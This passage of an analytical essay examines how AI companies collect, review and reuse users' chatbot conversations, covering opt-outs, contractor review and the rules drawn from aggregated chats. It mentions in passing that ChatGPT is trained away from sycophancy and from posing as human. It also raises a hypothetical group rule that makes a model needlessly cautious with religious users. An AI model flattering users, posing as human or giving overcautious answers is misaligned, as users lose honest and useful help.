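At both companies, opting out of training does not cover feedback. OpenAI uses what people share if training is on or if they provide feedback. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that allows Anthropic to use conversations even after an opt-out if people reported them through the feedback buttons or if Anthropic flagged them for safety review.

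These exceptions matter because methods like that of Mondal and colleagues look for signs that a reply pleased or annoyed someone. If Dana had switched training off and then given the advice about her family a thumbs-down, that click could have allowed the company to use the conversation anyway, probably without her realising it.

OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. It promises not to try to re-identify these chats unless the law requires it. De-identification protects Dana from some uses of her chat, but it would also make the chat hard to find if she later wanted it erased.

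OpenAI's opt-out applies to training, but its European policy separately allows the company to study how people use its services, and to use aggregated or de-identified data for research and new features. A company with similar terms could argue that it may draw a rule from aggregated chats and put that rule in a prompt, even if every user in the group had opted out of training. OpenAI does not say that it does this.

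OpenAI made a promise closer to Dana's case in the May 2026 version of its *US privacy policy*, which said that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. OpenAI could hardly keep this promise while working out a user's religion from remarks about gelatine and Friday evenings. But it might argue that a rule describes a group, so writing one doesn't involve inferring anything about a particular user. The European policy has no equivalent sentence, although European law is stricter about religious data. OpenAI revised the US policy in September, and the changes listed by ConductAtlas mostly concerned advertising and the removal of references to other products.

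### Google, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek

Intelligibberish's blog post *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026) includes Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in a brief comparison. It should be read with caution because it lists a 30-day retention period for ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. The entry on training at Meta comes from the study of American developers by King and colleagues.

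| | Training on consumer chats by default | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes (February 2026) | Yes, with reviewed chats kept for up to three years (February 2026) |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Depends on the plan (February 2026) | Contractors have reviewed users' images (2026), but enterprise accounts are exempt (February 2026) |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes (May 2025) | Yes, by contractors (August 2025) |

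Intelligibberish reports that Gemini keeps chats for 18 months by default and that users can change this period. If the figures are right, a chat that a reviewer has read may be kept 18 months longer than the rest of the user's history.

In early 2025, the privacy policy of the Chinese developer DeepSeek allowed the company to use people's chats to train and improve its technology, and it stored their data in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. A European in Dana's position would have had legal rights but little chance of enforcing them against a company that took this view.

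OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all treat business accounts differently from personal ones. A firm has more bargaining power than someone with a free account because it can negotiate a contract and take its business elsewhere. As a result, an employee who asks a company chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet may have stronger default protection than Dana has when she asks how to leave her community.

### Project Lily

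In what OpenAI internally calls Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to documents Cox reported on in September 2026, the contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

Both aims concern how a model should behave, so this is a documented case of a company using private conversations to adjust a model's values. OpenAI had already chosen the standard, as Anthropic had in its work on relationship advice. As far as is known, OpenAI's contractors do not sort users by religion or write rules about groups.

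A sycophantic model might rate sycophantic answers too generously, so there is good reason to have people review them. Human reviewers offer a separate judgment, but they have to read what the user wrote.

OpenAI tries to reduce the intrusion by running a filter first, but says that sensitive details can get through. It has released a version of the filter, called Privacy Filter, and uses a fine-tuned version internally. The released version looks for eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for religion, health or family relationships.

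On a standard test, the filter found 98% of the details it was meant to find. If real chats were like the test, it would miss about one such detail in 50. The larger problem for Dana is that the filter covers only eight categories of detail. It could replace her name and the date she plans to leave, but it would leave in the elder's threat and the brother who secretly passes her letters, because neither fits a category. The internal version may cover more.

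OpenAI warns that the public model is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss uncommon identifiers or ambiguous references. It recommends human review in sensitive fields such as law and medicine. That is sensible advice for a hospital cleaning its own records, but in Project Lily, people would have to read the text to check whether it was safe for others to read.

OpenAI's response to the reporting also left it unclear how well the company had informed users. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, 404 Media asked OpenAI before publication where it tells people that humans may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

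By December, OpenAI's help page stated fairly clearly that authorised staff and outside providers may see chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, to handle support requests, technical problems and legal matters, or to improve models. Opting out of training stops only the last of these. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content and trains staff in privacy, and it asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want "reviewed or used". Someone in Dana's position would have to leave out the reason she needed help to follow this advice.

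A help page is also easy to miss. Under the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, the duty to inform people applies when their data is collected, so a regulator could ask what Dana saw when she began using the chatbot, as well as what she could have found by searching.

Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that people at other companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent. The leaked documents do not by themselves show that the review was unlawful.

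Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this applies to users who have switched the relevant setting on, but since the 2025 change, users have had to switch it off to opt out. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic promises to separate chats from the user's ID before any review, limit access to a small number of people involved in training, and filter or obscure sensitive data. No comparable leak has shown whether Anthropic keeps these promises.

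### Meta's contractors

Accounts from Meta's contractors suggest that filtering can be much weaker in practice. In August 2025, four of them told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses while reviewing chats with Meta's AI. Smith (2025) summarised their accounts for Fortune in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. People talked to the chatbot as if to a friend or partner, and sent it selfies and explicit photos. The contractors, who worked through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr, said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies.

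Four people's accounts cannot show how often this happened, and the four could compare Meta only with the clients they had worked for. But Meta did not deny that contractors see personal information. A spokesperson told Fortune that Meta has strict policies on access, limits what contractors see, and tells them how to handle any personal information they encounter.

The spokesperson added that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information. A reviewer can't judge whether an answer suits a particular user without knowing something about that user. If a company checking the rule about religious minorities hid Dana's religion from reviewers, it would protect her privacy, but they couldn't tell whether the cautious answer was right for her.

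Similar disputes took place before chatbots became popular. Smith recalls reports that contractors for Apple and Amazon had listened to recordings from the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Promising to limit access is a familiar response to this problem, and outsiders still have few ways to check whether a company keeps its promise.

### Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers

Anthropic's 2026 pilot provides the most detailed public account of how a company controls research on its users' chats. The company let three groups study its data through Anthropic Insights: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders.

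Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers proposed questions, tested them on WildChat and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final questions and settings. After the analysis, staff read every cluster summary before passing it on.

Anthropic reports that staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters they reviewed in each study. These figures exclude the question it removed entirely from the Oxford results. It redacted clusters about misuse of Claude if they explained how people had got around its safeguards, and gave the researchers a brief reason for each change.

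The agreements also limited Anthropic's influence over the results. Anthropic could review the results only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that might help people break its usage policies. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of the method, but the partners could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic.

The partners' independence was real but limited. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the Insights analyses, and let the team that ran the programme make the final decision on what data to share. Those choices are understandable for a pilot, but a critic of the company might not have been invited. The public can now examine the same summaries the partners received, which makes the arrangement easier to check.

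Anthropic left out chats from Team, Enterprise and API customers (API customers are developers who build Claude into their own products). For the METR study, which used the coding tool Claude Code, it included only chats from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the 500,000 or so ordinary Claude chats in the Stanford and Oxford studies. If there was none, a person in Dana's position could have refused to let Anthropic train on their chats and still had one included in these samples.

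### Why research safeguards do not cover internal steering

Anthropic's privacy standard for the pilot does not cover its internal use of Insights. That limit is reasonable for a document about data releases, but a developer would use Insights internally to write rules for a model, and it can turn a cluster into a harmful rule without identifying anyone.

Some safeguards carry over. Anthropic says it put the pilot's outputs through the same legal and privacy review as its internal work. Its published rules for aggregate research require a minimum group size and keep raw conversations from staff. But a legal and privacy review may not cover whether a rule would be fair to the people it affects, or whether the company needs to guess their religion at all.

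Internal teams also have more freedom to adjust their questions. Anthropic says its internal teams refine their questions many times over several weeks. Its outside partners could not, because repeating the privacy review before sharing each new set of results would have made the studies impractical. Refining a question can make the findings more accurate, but it can also lead a team to stop, unintentionally, when it gets the answer it expected.

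When research is published, other people can read the question, compare the clusters with the conclusion, and object to such mistakes. If a product team misreads the same cluster and bases an unpublished rule on it, users see only the rule's effect on the chatbot's answers.

Anthropic gave its partners detailed warnings about how to read the clusters, and a developer would need them just as much. In the company's original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. Roughly 10% of Claude chats cover several topics, but Insights puts each chat in only one cluster. Dana's chat could end up under religion, family conflict or threats, and a rule based on only one of these would miss part of the problem.

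Research results can also reach other teams. When Insights reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company routinely shares the aggregated data with its Safeguards team, which deals with misuse. Few people would object to that, but it shows that a promise to analyse chats "for research" may not determine who acts on the results. The company would therefore need a separate check before a finding becomes a rule.

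### Controls at each stage

The controls now in place are strongest while a company is analysing chats and weakest once it has written a rule.

| Stage | Existing control | Outside evidence | Missing control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting chats | OpenAI and Anthropic let users opt out of training | Outsiders can read the terms but cannot see whether the companies follow them | A stated purpose that covers rules about groups |
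| Reading and labelling | OpenAI filters personal details; Anthropic removes user IDs | Cox found sensitive details in OpenAI's prompts; nothing comparable for Anthropic | A published limit on the labels a model may assign |
| Combining chats | Anthropic sets minimum group sizes; Google adds noise in some products | Imperial audited one Anthropic release; outsiders can inspect the software behind Google's Recorder system | Review by members of the group |
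| Approving a rule | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their main value specifications | Anyone can read these, but not unpublished rubrics | A record of where each rule came from |
| Applying a rule | OpenAI tells European users they may object to some uses and correct their data | No known test on a group rule | An expiry date and a route of appeal |

The easiest fix would be for companies to tell users that their conversations may be used to set a model's values. OpenAI tells users that their data helps it understand "user needs and preferences". Anthropic's *Model training notice* mentions research on how people use AI, and training that aligns models with human values. A company could claim that either description covers the rule about religious minorities, but Dana would be unlikely to guess it. Some users would opt out if the company named the practice plainly, which is a drawback for the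 company but also a reason to tell them.

Asking a group to review rules about its own members would take more work. OpenAI has asked clinicians to help with its guidance on mental health and members of the public to rank answers, which shows that companies can involve outsiders before they settle on a rule. But neither effort asked members of a particular group to approve a rule about themselves. A company that did so would also need to explain any decision to overrule them.

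Anthropic already publishes much of the information a record of origin would need. For each outside study, it lists the questions, the criteria for including conversations, the products sampled, the number of conversations and the length of the sampling period. A company could attach these details to every rule it draws from chats, along with the definition of the group, the error rate of its labels and the name of the team that approved the rule. It could do so without quoting Dana or keeping a permanent list of accounts. A developer who later doubted the rule could then see, for example, that it came from several hundred complaints and that nobody had asked satisfied users.

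Companies set time limits for logs, but they have announced no equivalent for rules inferred from them. Anthropic's terms allow it to keep a chat for five years if the user lets it train on the chat. A rule drawn from that chat could last longer. It could even remain after the problem it was meant to solve is gone, because users were reacting to how an older model behaved. If a newer model no longer responds as if everyone can turn to their family, extra caution towards religious minorities does only harm. A company could let a rule in a prompt lapse after a year unless someone retested and renewed it. If the rule had become part of a model's training, the company could at least retest it before training the next model.

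A way to appeal is the hardest safeguard to provide, because the people who need it may not know that a rule exists. OpenAI lets people ask it to correct false statements that ChatGPT makes about them. But the devout user received an oddly cautious answer about her parents, which is not a false statement she could report. The company could tell her when a group rule has shaped an answer, let her remove the label, and forward repeated objections to someone who can change the rule.

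Without such a route, she can only press thumbs-down. The company might then count her click as permission to use the conversation, and a model used to identify group norms might record the click as another complaint from a religious minority about family advice.
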